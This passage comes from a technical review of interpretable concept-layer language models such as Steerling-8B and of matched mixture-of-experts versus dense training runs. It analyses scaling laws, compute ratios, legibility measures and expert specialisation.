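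An earlier version of the project makes this less clear. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described a concept layer that passed only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$ to the final step. They trained three sizes of autoregressive model, which predicts the next token, and three sizes of diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens. Each had a twin with the same transformer and data but no concept layer. Each model's accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, stayed close to its twin's throughout training.

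Taken at face value, that is a data ratio near 1 even without a residual. But Madsen and colleagues later observed that ordinary benchmark accuracy in models with around a billion parameters is too close to random to distinguish one design from another, so the overlapping curves may be weak evidence for that ratio. The designs may also differ. The later one saves memory by compressing the directions of the unknown concepts, so $\hat{u}$ can vary along only 256 dimensions. The model that did badly without its residual has 2,304, which could be why the residual mattered so much there.

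Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The model had been trained with parts of its residual missing, so it had learned to work with less of it. It also kept its unknown concepts, which can carry a lot of information that nobody has named.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Koh and colleagues could use labels that radiologists had already made. No such labels existed for the text that language models learn from, so Madsen and colleagues built an automatic system called Atlas.

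They started with 6.6 million documents, split them into 44 million chunks, and had a 24-billion-parameter language model write short tags for each chunk, such as "fishing techniques" or "informational guide". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them unique. They grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent clusters, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to assign the resulting concepts to any chunk, and ran it on 11 billion chunks containing 1.5 trillion tokens.

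Human labelling on this scale would be out of the question. At one cent per chunk it would cost $110 million. Madsen and colleagues do not give the cost of the automatic version, but it can be estimated. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so labelling took about

$$2 \times (0.6 \times 10^9) \times (1.5 \times 10^{12}) = 1.8 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. Training Steerling-8B took $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, so the labels added about 2%. Writing the original tags probably added a similar amount or less, because the larger model saw only a small sample of the text.

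The proportion is much higher for small models, because labelling a token takes the same compute regardless of the size of the model trained on it. For a concept model with a 400-million-parameter transformer, labelling adds nearly 30% to the compute per training token. The compute figures in the scaling experiments do not include labelling. However, a developer who trains many models on the same text has to label it only once.

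The labels are also noisy. Another language model rated how strongly the assigned concepts were present in held-out chunks, and its ratings averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means moderately present. On smaller samples of tags and concepts, human ratings were about 0.4 points higher. The concept names seem reasonable, though. Human annotators saw lists of words typical of 34 concepts and rated possible names for them without knowing who had written each one. The automatic names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

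The scaling experiments also lack a multitask control like the one in the knee X-ray experiment. Here, that control would be a language model that learns to predict the concepts but doesn't build its output from them. Without it, we can't tell whether the labels help language modelling while the layer hurts it. The labels might well help, since they contain knowledge from other models that trained on other data.

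### Losses at equal compute

The main experiment is an IsoFLOP sweep over four model families, autoregressive and diffusion models with and without the concept layer. At each compute budget, Madsen and colleagues trained four to six model sizes per family, fitted a parabola to their losses, and took its lowest point. They then fitted a power law through each family's four lowest points. The last column gives the irreducible loss, which they estimated in a separate fit.

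| Family | Budgets (operations) | Loss exponent (90% interval) | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6×10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1×10²⁰ | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | 6×10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1×10²⁰ | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 |

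The paper describes the sweep as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the listed budgets differ by a factor of only about 50. The budgets for models with and without the concept layer overlap only from about 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰, so the evidence for how the layer's penalty changes with scale comes from roughly a tenfold range.

They conclude that the concept layer brings "a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and that its cost does not grow with scale. The losses appear only in graphs, so the size of the offset has to be estimated. For diffusion models with concepts, extending their power law to Steerling-8B's budget gives a loss of 2.25. Working backwards from there, the loss at 10²⁰ operations is

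$$2.25 \times \left(\frac{7.6 \times 10^{22}}{10^{20}}\right)^{0.072} \approx 3.63.$$

The best ordinary diffusion model with that budget seems to reach about 3.4. To match it, the concept model would need its compute multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{3.63}{3.4}\right)^{1/0.072} \approx 2.5.$$

This figure is rough, because misjudging the ordinary model's loss by 0.05 would change it to about 2 or 3. The autoregressive graphs suggest a similar ratio of about 3, since concept models with 3.1×10²⁰ operations seem to do no better than ordinary ones with 10²⁰. So although the difference in loss is small, making up for it takes substantial extra compute at these budgets.

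### Why the steeper slopes mislead

If the offset were fixed, the lines for ordinary and concept models would be parallel on a log-log plot of loss against compute, and concept models would need the same multiple of ordinary models' compute at every scale. Ismail and colleagues found nearly parallel lines, but in the later sweep the concept models improve faster, and the intervals for the exponents don't overlap. If we extend the diffusion lines from the estimate above, the concept models overtake the ordinary ones at about 3×10²¹ operations, less than a twentieth of Steerling-8B's budget. Beyond that point, a legible model would need less compute than an ordinary one to reach the same loss.

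Madsen and colleagues do not claim this, because they think the steep slopes come from using the same concept library at every size. The library accounts for about 89% of all parameters when the transformer has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. By their formula for counting compute, the concept layer nearly triples the arithmetic per token in the smallest model, but adds about 20% at 400 million parameters and 3% to 4% at 8 billion. Part of the apparent rapid improvement therefore comes from this overhead shrinking relative to the model, which can't continue once the overhead is nearly gone.

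Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72 instead of the 2.25 predicted by the steep line, which confirms that the line does not continue. The fit with an irreducible loss came much closer, predicting 2.61, and Madsen and colleagues present this as evidence that the performance of legible models is predictable. But two of the fit's results are hard to believe. It gives the concept models a lower irreducible loss than ordinary models, although the concept layer can't make the same text more predictable. It also implies that an ordinary diffusion model with unlimited compute would reach only 2.66, barely better than Steerling-8B. The uncertainty is so wide (1.95 to 2.84 for the ordinary diffusion models) that we can conclude little from either result.

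The estimates of the best model size are unstable too. The concept layer makes the best size grow faster with compute in autoregressive models and more slowly in diffusion models. Nobody has suggested why it should have opposite effects.

The arithmetic overhead explains only part of the compute ratio of 2.5 at 10²⁰ operations, because it adds just 20% to the compute per token. The rest presumably comes from the competing losses and the dropout. That part could shrink in larger models, which have more capacity to satisfy several losses at once, or it could stay the same. Measuring it at 8 billion parameters would require an ordinary model of that size trained in the same way as Steerling-8B.

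### Steerling-8B and its peers

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with models from other developers instead of training that ordinary model. The project's headline result is that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the other models' average benchmark score, although they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code.

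The table gives average scores in percent. The first column covers all seven benchmarks. The second leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The third covers six benchmarks, some of them not among the seven, after each developer had trained its model to follow instructions.

| Model | Seven benchmarks | Without GSM8K | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 | 33.6 |
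| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 | – |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The claim is accurate for the first column, where Steerling-8B is 11% below the average of the others. The gap grows to 26% after instruction training. Steerling-8B beats LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek on the seven benchmarks, but it falls behind both without GSM8K, where it scores 44.4% and they score 13.1% and 17.4%.

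Mathematical training data probably explains most of that advantage. After its main training run, Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on GSM8K, about the same as LLaMA 2. Madsen and colleagues then tried several data mixtures, training on 10 billion tokens of each. The mixture with the most mathematics tripled the score to 44.1% with less than 1% more data, and the concept layer was in place before and after. Because training data differs so much between developers, the comparison can't measure sample efficiency.

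Other differences put Steerling-8B at a disadvantage. It is a diffusion model, while all the others except LLaDA are autoregressive. Its developers also made the mistake of increasing the proportion of masked tokens during training until the model had little context left to learn from, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by about a quarter from its peak. This mistake had nothing to do with concepts, and an ordinary model trained the same way would presumably have scored worse too.

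Even a smaller gap in loss would not show that the layer barely raises the compute needed to reach a given loss. If loss scales with compute to the power −0.06, an ordinary model trained with a sixteenth of the compute has a loss only about 18% higher.

Madsen and colleagues tested a later addition to Steerling-8B against a matched control. They trained two copies of the partly trained model on the same 10 billion tokens, and one copy also had four short phases of practice in responding to artificially activated concepts. The copies' scores differed by at most 1.6 percentage points on five benchmarks, with each copy ahead on some. This suggests that making an existing concept layer easier to use takes little extra compute.

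### Legibility measures that improve with scale

More surprisingly, Madsen and colleagues claim that the models become more legible as they grow. They track four measures. Concept loss is the error in predicting the labels. Independence loss is the correlation between known and unknown concepts. Concept contribution is the share of the output scores that comes from known and unknown concepts instead of the residual. Alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well each known concept's name matches the words that the concept promotes most strongly. All four improved with compute in both autoregressive and diffusion models.

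Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) distinguishes the effect of model size from that of data. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and at separating known concepts from unknown ones. Alignment depended mainly on the number of training tokens. Guide Labs suggests that a larger hidden state has room for more concepts, while more data clarifies what each one means. If that is right, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose which kind of legibility to favour. The data result also contrasts with the findings of Gao and colleagues, whose weight-sparse models generally became less legible with more training, as measured by circuit size.

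The trends are less regular in the single large run. Steerling-8B's alignment rating peaked near 4 in the first third of training and ended at 3.73. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the heavy masking and the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions. The later run on mathematics and code reduced the loss from 1.91 to 1.55, but instruction training raised it to 2.86.

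Guide Labs says the independence loss was better than predicted from the small models. That is true of the fit based on compute alone, which predicted 2.16, while the actual loss was 1.55. But the more detailed fit, which used model size and data separately, predicted 0.62, and the actual loss was about two and a half times that.

Some of the measures are also easy to score well on. A chunk has only a few of the 33,732 concepts, so a model can achieve a tiny concept loss by predicting "absent" almost everywhere. In a test of the automatic labeller, it assigned about eight concepts per chunk. With that many, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, $p = 8.3/33{,}732$, would have a concept loss of about

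$$p\,(1 - \ln p) \approx 0.0023.$$

Steerling-8B's concept loss is 0.002, but a good concept detector and a useless one can have nearly the same loss. The model clearly learned more than the loss alone indicates, because Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text.

Steerling-8B's concept contribution is 88% before instruction training, but this measure includes unknown concepts as well as known ones. If the known concepts add 1 to a token's score, the unknown ones add 6 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 87.5%, although the known concepts supply only an eighth of the score. The measure also ignores signs. If the known concepts add 5, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 91%, even though the known and unknown concepts cancel out and the final score equals the residual's contribution.

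### Learning to look legible

A more basic objection is that these models are trained on much of what the measures test. The concept loss and the independence loss are part of the training loss, and the reconstruction loss and dropout push up concept contribution. Larger models generally achieve lower training losses, so we would expect these measures to improve with scale. A model can also score well on them without becoming easier to understand. For example, the independence loss detects only linear relationships and adjusts only the unknown concepts, so a known concept called "sports" can still carry information about gender.

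Madsen and colleagues answer part of this. They say the measures test necessary conditions for the layer to work as designed, which is a weaker claim than saying the model is legible. They also include alignment because no loss in the scaling experiments trains for it directly. The models had to learn which words go with a concept by predicting text and chunk labels together. Alignment is the best evidence that the concepts mean roughly what their names suggest. Its weakness is that the judge is the same 24-billion-parameter language model that named the concepts. The human study supports the names but did not test the directions that Steerling-8B learned.

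A stronger check is to use the concepts for something the model wasn't trained to do. If a concept's direction represents the concept it is named after, adding that direction to the hidden state, called steering, should make the model write about the concept. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 random concepts near the end of the main training run, when alignment and concept contribution looked healthy. A judge rated how strongly each concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. Steering scored 1.07, slightly better than the 0.91 for describing the concept in the prompt, but it made the text much less fluent. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers steered toward them.

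They then trained the model to respond to steering, so that adding a concept's direction would activate the concept and make the output favour words typical of it. The steering score rose to 1.25 and fluency improved slightly, though it stayed well below that of the prompted text. Because they had now trained the model for steering, the score was no longer an independent test. Training on typical words is also close to training on alignment. The first steering test is therefore more informative, and it showed that many concepts with good scores could not yet control the model.

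The layer also explains only the last step of the computation. It shows that a hidden state represents concepts such as criminal trials and a formal tone, but the 32 transformer layers that produced that state are as opaque as before. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and define interpretability relative to particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output. By that definition Steerling-8B is legible, because the contributions are exact sums. A readable circuit like those Gao and colleagues found in their sparse models would explain much more about how it solves a mathematics problem.

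### Other concept-based language models

Barbiero and colleagues are more optimistic in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (June 2026). They derive their designs using mathematics from Lagrangian mechanics, a formulation of physics. Madsen and colleagues take a more practical approach but say their design rests on similar principles. According to the theory, these designs keep full expressive power, but the modular networks of Boopathy and colleagues showed that this does not determine how quickly a model learns. The language models that matched opaque equivalents are more relevant evidence, but models can reach equal final performance even if the data or compute ratio is well above 1.

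Other researchers have used similar layers in smaller models. In 2024, a group that included Ismail extended concept bottlenecks from classification to generation and introduced the channel for unknown concepts. Later work applied the approach to predicting how single cells would look under different conditions and to protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences as ordinary language models learn from text. Biology suits this approach because many relevant properties are already named and measured. Concept bottlenecks for text classification have used short lists of concepts written by a chatbot, such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles.

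Some designs don't use a list of named concepts. Backpack language models give each word several "sense" vectors and predict text from a weighted sum of them. PRISM, from 2026, builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. Neither needs anything like Atlas, but a person has to work out afterwards what each sense or prototype represents. According to Madsen and colleagues, all these models are much smaller than Steerling-8B and use far fewer concepts, so they can't provide the missing comparison at 8 billion parameters.

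## Matched training runs of mixture-of-experts and dense models

Steerling-8B has no matched conventional model to compare it with, but many mixture-of-experts models have a matched dense one, because developers use mixture-of-experts to save money and want to know how much they save. Experts are a kind of module, though not necessarily a legible one, so these comparisons show how quickly a modular network can learn at scale. A few researchers have also added rules that make the modules more independent, which lets them measure any loss from modularity separately.

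### What the comparison holds equal

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, three times as many as running the finished model. For $N_a$ active parameters and $D$ tokens, total compute is about

$$C \approx 6 N_a D.$$

Extra experts that do not run on a given token therefore add room for knowledge but almost no arithmetic.

A mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active and 14 billion total parameters needs about $7.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations to train on 130 billion tokens, the same as a dense model with 1 billion parameters. A dense model with 14 billion parameters would need 14 times as many operations for the same text, or could train on only about 9 billion tokens with the same compute. Per token, we expect the mixture of experts to learn faster than the small dense model, which has fewer weights, and more slowly than the large one, which uses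 all its weights for every token. Its data ratio can therefore be below or above 1, depending on which dense model the researchers compare it with.

| Held equal | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| Tokens and active parameters, and so compute | The mixture of experts stores more parameters |
| Tokens and final loss | The dense model uses more compute |
| Compute and total parameters | The mixture of experts trains on more tokens |
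| Compute, total parameters and unique text | The mixture of experts repeats its text more often |

### A seventh of the compute on the same tokens

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters for *Towards Greater Leverage*. They measured "efficiency leverage", the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a mixture of experts needs to reach the same loss. This is the inverse of the compute ratio, so a leverage of 7 is a compute ratio of about 0.14.

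Tian and colleagues held the compute per token fixed and varied the total number of experts. At every compute budget, the loss fell as the share of active experts fell, down to 0.8%, the lowest share they tried. The advantage over dense models also grew with the budget. For a design with 3.1% of its experts active, their fitted formula gives a leverage of about 4.5 at 10²⁰ operations and a little over 7 at 10²². The experiments behind the formula stopped at 3×10²⁰, so they trained two more models to test the larger figure.

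The mixture-of-experts model, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.855 billion are active. The dense model has 6.1 billion. Both were trained on the same 1 trillion tokens and ended with losses within about 0.01 of each other. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks, and the dense model averaged 44.0. The dense model has just over seven times as many active parameters, so the ratio of Ling-mini-beta's compute to the dense model's was about 0.14, and the data ratio was about 1.

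The models' scores on some individual tests differ much more than their averages. The dense model scored 48.0 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, while Ling-mini-beta scored 35.7. The mixture of experts led by 16 points on one programming test. Both models trained on several times as many tokens as the team's scaling laws recommend for their budgets, and the ratio might be different for models of the best size for those budgets.

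Early in training, the dense model's loss fell faster, so a shorter experiment would have favoured it. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that mixtures of experts lose their advantage beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to the study's fixed dataset, which probably left the mixtures of experts undertrained.

### Equal memory

Experts take up memory even when they don't run, so a developer with limited memory might do better with a dense model that fills it. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, studied this by fitting one law to over 280 dense and mixture-of-experts models:

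$$L = \frac{A_E}{N_a^{\,p_E}} + \frac{B_E}{D^{\,q_E}} + c.$$

Here $E$ is the number of experts, which is one for a dense model. The first term is the loss from having too few active parameters, the second is the loss from having too little data, and $c$ is the unavoidable loss. The values of $A_E$, $p_E$, $B_E$ and $q_E$, fitted to the runs, change with the number of experts, and so does the best balance between model size and data.

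With 10²⁰ operations, the best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens. The best model with 32 experts has 0.67 billion active parameters and trains on 24.9 billion tokens, about 2.6 times as many. With 10²² operations, the best 32-expert model trains on about 1.5 times as many tokens as the best dense model. Under Ant Group's scaling laws, the best mixture-of-experts model also trains on more tokens than the best dense model, but the difference grows with the budget. A developer therefore needs more text to get the full saving in compute from a mixture of experts.

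Ludziejewski and colleagues then trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters each, using equal compute. The models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense model. They needed 36% and 61% fewer operations per token, respectively, so they could train on about 1.6 and 2.6 times as many tokens. The result clearly favors mixture-of-experts models when compute and memory are fixed, but it doesn't show that they learn more from each token.

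The advantage disappears when compute is large enough relative to memory. On a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, the law recommends at least 32 experts for a budget of 10²¹ operations, 16 for 10²², 8 for 10²³, and a dense model for 10²⁴. Presumably, with that much compute and so little memory, the model already trains on an enormous number of tokens, and the developer gains more by using every stored weight on each one.

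*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) added the condition that both designs get the same unique text. Li and colleagues trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion. At both sizes, a mixture of experts with about 20% of its parameters active beat the dense model. Such a model can process roughly five times as many tokens as the dense model for the same compute. Li and colleagues supplied the extra tokens by repeating the text, and the mixture of experts stayed ahead.

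The best share of 20% and Ant Group's finding that fewer active experts are always better come from different comparisons. Tian and colleagues at Ant Group fixed the compute per token, so lowering the share of active experts increased the number of stored parameters. Li and colleagues, who found the 20% figure, fixed the stored parameters, so a lower share reduced the compute per token.

In *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that mixtures of experts used data about 16.37% more efficiently than dense models at similar compute, which would be a data ratio of roughly 0.85. Their models had eight experts and at most 3 billion active parameters. Current models often have hundreds of experts, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

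### Chip time instead of arithmetic

All these comparisons count arithmetic operations, but developers pay for the time their chips are running. Sarkar, Tang and Zha examined the difference at Amazon in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (August 2026). They fitted a scaling law to roughly 150 mixture-of-experts models with up to 79 billion total parameters. Under that law, the best model for any given number of operations was the sparsest in the range they tested, with about 98% of its parameters inactive on each token.

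Sparser models use chips less efficiently. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must travel to their experts and back, and each expert handles a small batch that leaves much of the chip idle. In Sarkar and colleagues' performance model, the sparsest design on a cluster of 512 chips takes 1.70 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse one. Splitting the experts into smaller pieces can slow training further.

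When the cluster and training time were fixed instead of the number of operations, the best share of inactive parameters was between about 91.5% and 96.3%. For example, with 32 chips for five days, the best design had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one.

The reasoning was checked with real training runs of a model with 250 billion total parameters and another with 126 billion and smaller experts. When loss was measured against operations, the model with smaller experts was ahead for much of training, and the larger model caught up only near the end. But the larger model used its chips about 1.2 times as efficiently, so it took the lead much earlier when loss was measured against chip time.

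These overheads reduce the compute advantage but don't cancel it. If Ling-mini-beta took 1.7 times as long per operation as its dense competitor, its sevenfold advantage would shrink to about fourfold, or a compute ratio of 0.24. The real overhead could be larger, because the factor of 1.7 comes from comparing sparse models with each other, not with a dense one.

### Repeated text

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixtures of experts, which do best with plenty of text, keep their advantage when text is scarce. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, they trained dense models and mixtures of experts with the same number of active parameters on the same number of tokens, then reduced the amount of unique text and repeated the rest to keep the total the same. Their smallest models had 80 million active parameters and trained on 1.6 billion tokens, of which only 50 million were unique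 when the text was repeated 32 times.

Repeating the training text about eight times did little harm to the small dense models, but it began to harm the mixtures of experts at four repetitions. The mixtures of experts still performed better than the dense models at 16 repetitions, but worse at 32. The pattern was similar for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles.

How much a model overfit, or memorised its training text at the expense of performance on new text, depended mainly on its total parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters deteriorated faster than a mixture of experts with 158 million total parameters and more slowly than one with 244 million, though both mixtures had only 80 million active parameters. This supports the earlier doubt about theoretical bounds that count only active weights when estimating how much data a model needs.

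Part of the explanation may be that routing settles early. A tenth of the way through training, 60% of test tokens already had the same top expert as at the previous checkpoint, and by the end over 95% did. Each expert is therefore trained repeatedly on much the same small portion of the text. Reducing overfitting may not require changing the routing, however. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduced overfitting even though routing remained stable.

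With strong dropout, mixtures of experts stayed ahead of dense models even when the data was repeated 64 times. But strong dropout made models worse when there was little repetition, and no method fully made up for the missing text. Mixtures of experts therefore still save compute over a few passes through the data without special treatment, but over many passes they do so only with dropout or something similar.

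### Experts that can work separately

An ordinary mixture-of-experts model performs poorly when most of its experts are removed, even on a narrow subject, because tokens in the same document go to many different experts. FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX avoid this by training experts on separate human-chosen domains, such as mathematics and code, and then merging them into one model. This requires domain labels and fixes in advance which domain each expert is trained on.

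ModuleFormer (2023) used a training loss that strengthens the statistical link between tokens and experts, so it needed no labels. Its developers compared it only with dense models. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried to reproduce it in *EMO* and found that it did no better than a standard mixture of experts and deteriorated badly with less than 40% of its experts.

Their own model, EMO, relies on the fact that the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject. During training, all tokens in a document have to choose their experts from a shared pool. Suppose the router gives expert $i$ a probability $p_t(i)$ for token $t$. EMO averages these probabilities over the document's $T$ tokens and puts the $d$ experts with the highest averages into the pool $\mathcal{D}$. It then rescales each token's probabilities within the pool:

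$$\bar{p}(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(i), \qquad \hat{p}_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} p_t(j)} \ \text{ for } i \in \mathcal{D}.$$

Experts outside the pool get a probability of zero, and each token uses the $k$ experts with the highest remaining probabilities.

For example, a document might have three tokens, and the model might have four experts, with a pool of two and one expert per token. The router's probabilities are as follows.

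| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Token 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The pool consists of A and B. Token 2 would normally go to D, but its rescaled probabilities are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, so it goes to B.

### The conflict with load balancing

The shared pool conflicts with the usual penalty for uneven use of experts. For $n$ experts, the penalty is $n\sum_i f_i P_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is its average probability. If tokens are spread evenly over all 127 of EMO's selectable experts, the penalty is 1. If a document's tokens are spread evenly over a pool of only 32, its penalty is 127/32, or about 4.

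Developers often calculate the penalty within small batches that contain only a few documents. This pushes each document's tokens to spread across all the experts, which the pool is meant to prevent, and it made EMO's training unstable. Wang and colleagues instead calculated the shares $f_i$ over many more documents. Different documents can use different pools, so tokens can be spread evenly across all the experts overall while each document uses only some of them.

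Models that always trained with pools of 32 experts performed best when run with about 32 and worse when run with all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a random pool size for each document, from the eight experts that a token uses to the full set. The average pool contains about half of the experts, so the rule is often a fairly loose restriction.

### What the matched runs show

EMO has 1 billion active parameters, 14 billion total parameters, and 128 experts, including one that runs on every token. Wang and colleagues trained a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture on the same data. For shorter runs, they also trained a dense model with the same number of active parameters. The table gives the scores in percent. The first column of scores is an average over nine multiple-choice tests, and the second is an average over five tests in which the model writes its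 own answer.

| Model | Tokens | Multiple choice | Written answers | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 130 billion | 54.1 | 41.5 | 33.0 | 12.2 | 2.7 |
| Standard MoE | 130 billion | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| EMO | 130 billion | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |
| Standard MoE | 1 trillion | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 1 trillion | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |

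With the same tokens and roughly the same compute, expert sparsity raised the multiple-choice average by 6 points, more than the standard model gained from nearly eight times as much text. The modular rule's shared pool then lowered the average by 1 point. EMO learned much faster than the dense model, but all of its advantage on the multiple-choice tests came from expert sparsity.

Wang and colleagues describe EMO as matching the standard model. EMO scores slightly higher on MMLU and lower on the other four measures, in both the short and the long runs. The gaps are at most 1.9 points and each comparison uses one training run per model, so chance could account for some of them.

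The standard model's two runs allow a rough conversion into a cost ratio. If its multiple-choice average rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, it would have reached EMO's 63.1 after about

$$1000 \times \left(\frac{130}{1000}\right)^{(63.9 - 63.1)/(63.9 - 60.1)} \approx 650$$

billion tokens. EMO needed 1 trillion, a ratio of about 1.5. The same calculation gives between 1.5 and 1.6 for written answers, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, and 0.85 for MMLU. Compute per token is nearly equal, so these are both data and compute ratios. Two points are not enough to establish a curve, and the long runs also ended with 50 billion extra tokens at a falling learning rate, so the true ratio could be quite different. But a loss of about 1 point can still correspond to a lot of extra training.

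Ordinary design improvements can outweigh a disadvantage of this size. OLMoE, an older model with half as many experts and the same number of active parameters, scored 63.5 on the multiple-choice tests after training on 5 trillion tokens from the same dataset. The newer standard model scored slightly higher after training on a fifth as many tokens.

### Keeping only some of the experts

In return, EMO can run with only a small share of its experts. To pick experts for a subject such as physics, Wang and colleagues ran the model on sample questions and kept the experts with the highest average routing probabilities. One to five samples were often enough. When each model kept 25% of its experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on individual subjects, while the standard model lost about 10. At 12.5%, the losses were about 3 and 15 points.

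In the shorter runs, EMO's subsets of 8 and 32 experts also matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch, except on a category of miscellaneous questions. Wang and colleagues leave this category out of their averages because it has no single subject. The experts can therefore work separately on recognisable subjects, but these results don't show whether a person can tell what each expert does.

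Much of this modularity can be added late in training. Wang and colleagues trained the standard model on 1 trillion tokens, then applied the shared-pool rule only for the final 50 billion. With all its experts, the model scored 42.3 on MMLU, almost the same as before. With a quarter of them, it scored 38.8, compared with 41.4 for the model that had followed the rule from the start. A developer could therefore train a standard model for about 95% of the run and add the rule at the end. The model would be less modular than one trained with the rule throughout, but there would be little effect on how fast it learns before the rule is added.

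## What the experts in trained models turn out to do

EMO's experts specialize by subject because a training rule pushes them to. Ordinary mixtures of experts have no such rule, but they might still develop experts that people can understand. If so, developers already get some legibility as a side effect of a design they chose to save compute. Several teams have inspected trained models and reached different conclusions, partly because some looked at single neurons, some at whole experts and some at the router.

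### Topics or tokens

Researchers first disagreed about whether experts specialise in subjects, such as biology, or in surface properties of text, such as punctuation. In 2024 Mixtral's developers counted how often each of the model's eight experts per layer processed text from different sources. They were surprised to "not observe obvious patterns in the assignment of experts" by topic (quoted in *RouterInterp*), and routing seemed to follow syntax more closely. OpenMoE's developers, studying another 2024 model, found that the choice of expert depended largely on the token itself. OLMoE's and DeepSeek's developers, however, reported experts that favoured particular domains.

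Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, point out that both sides used a crude method, counting selections on labelled text. Someone has to choose the subjects in advance, and there are usually only a few. The labels describe whole documents, while the router decides token by token, so the story in a word problem about trains counts as mathematics. Counting selections also ignores how much each expert contributes, so an expert with a router share of 0.05 counts as much as one with a share of 0.5.

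*RouterInterp* repeated Mixtral's test on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. A few experts received a disproportionately large amount of code or scientific papers. But for most experts, no kind of text made up a larger share of their tokens than of the whole collection, so the experts in this model are not divided by source. They could still specialise in something narrower than a subject.

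### Probing single neurons

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared the neurons inside experts with those in dense models. They used six models of each type and 58 concepts, such as verbs, numerators and function calls in code. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept. They then picked the few neurons whose average activity differed most between the two halves, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the concept from those neurons alone. If a probe does well with a single neuron, the concept isn't spread over many neurons.

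They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a probe's positive answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of true cases that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Probes on experts often did nearly as well with one neuron as with many. Probes on dense models did much worse with one neuron and partly caught up as they got more. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token. Mixtral, which uses a quarter, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about as many total parameters and seven times as many active ones. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, rather than the larger number of stored parameters, makes the neurons less polysemantic.

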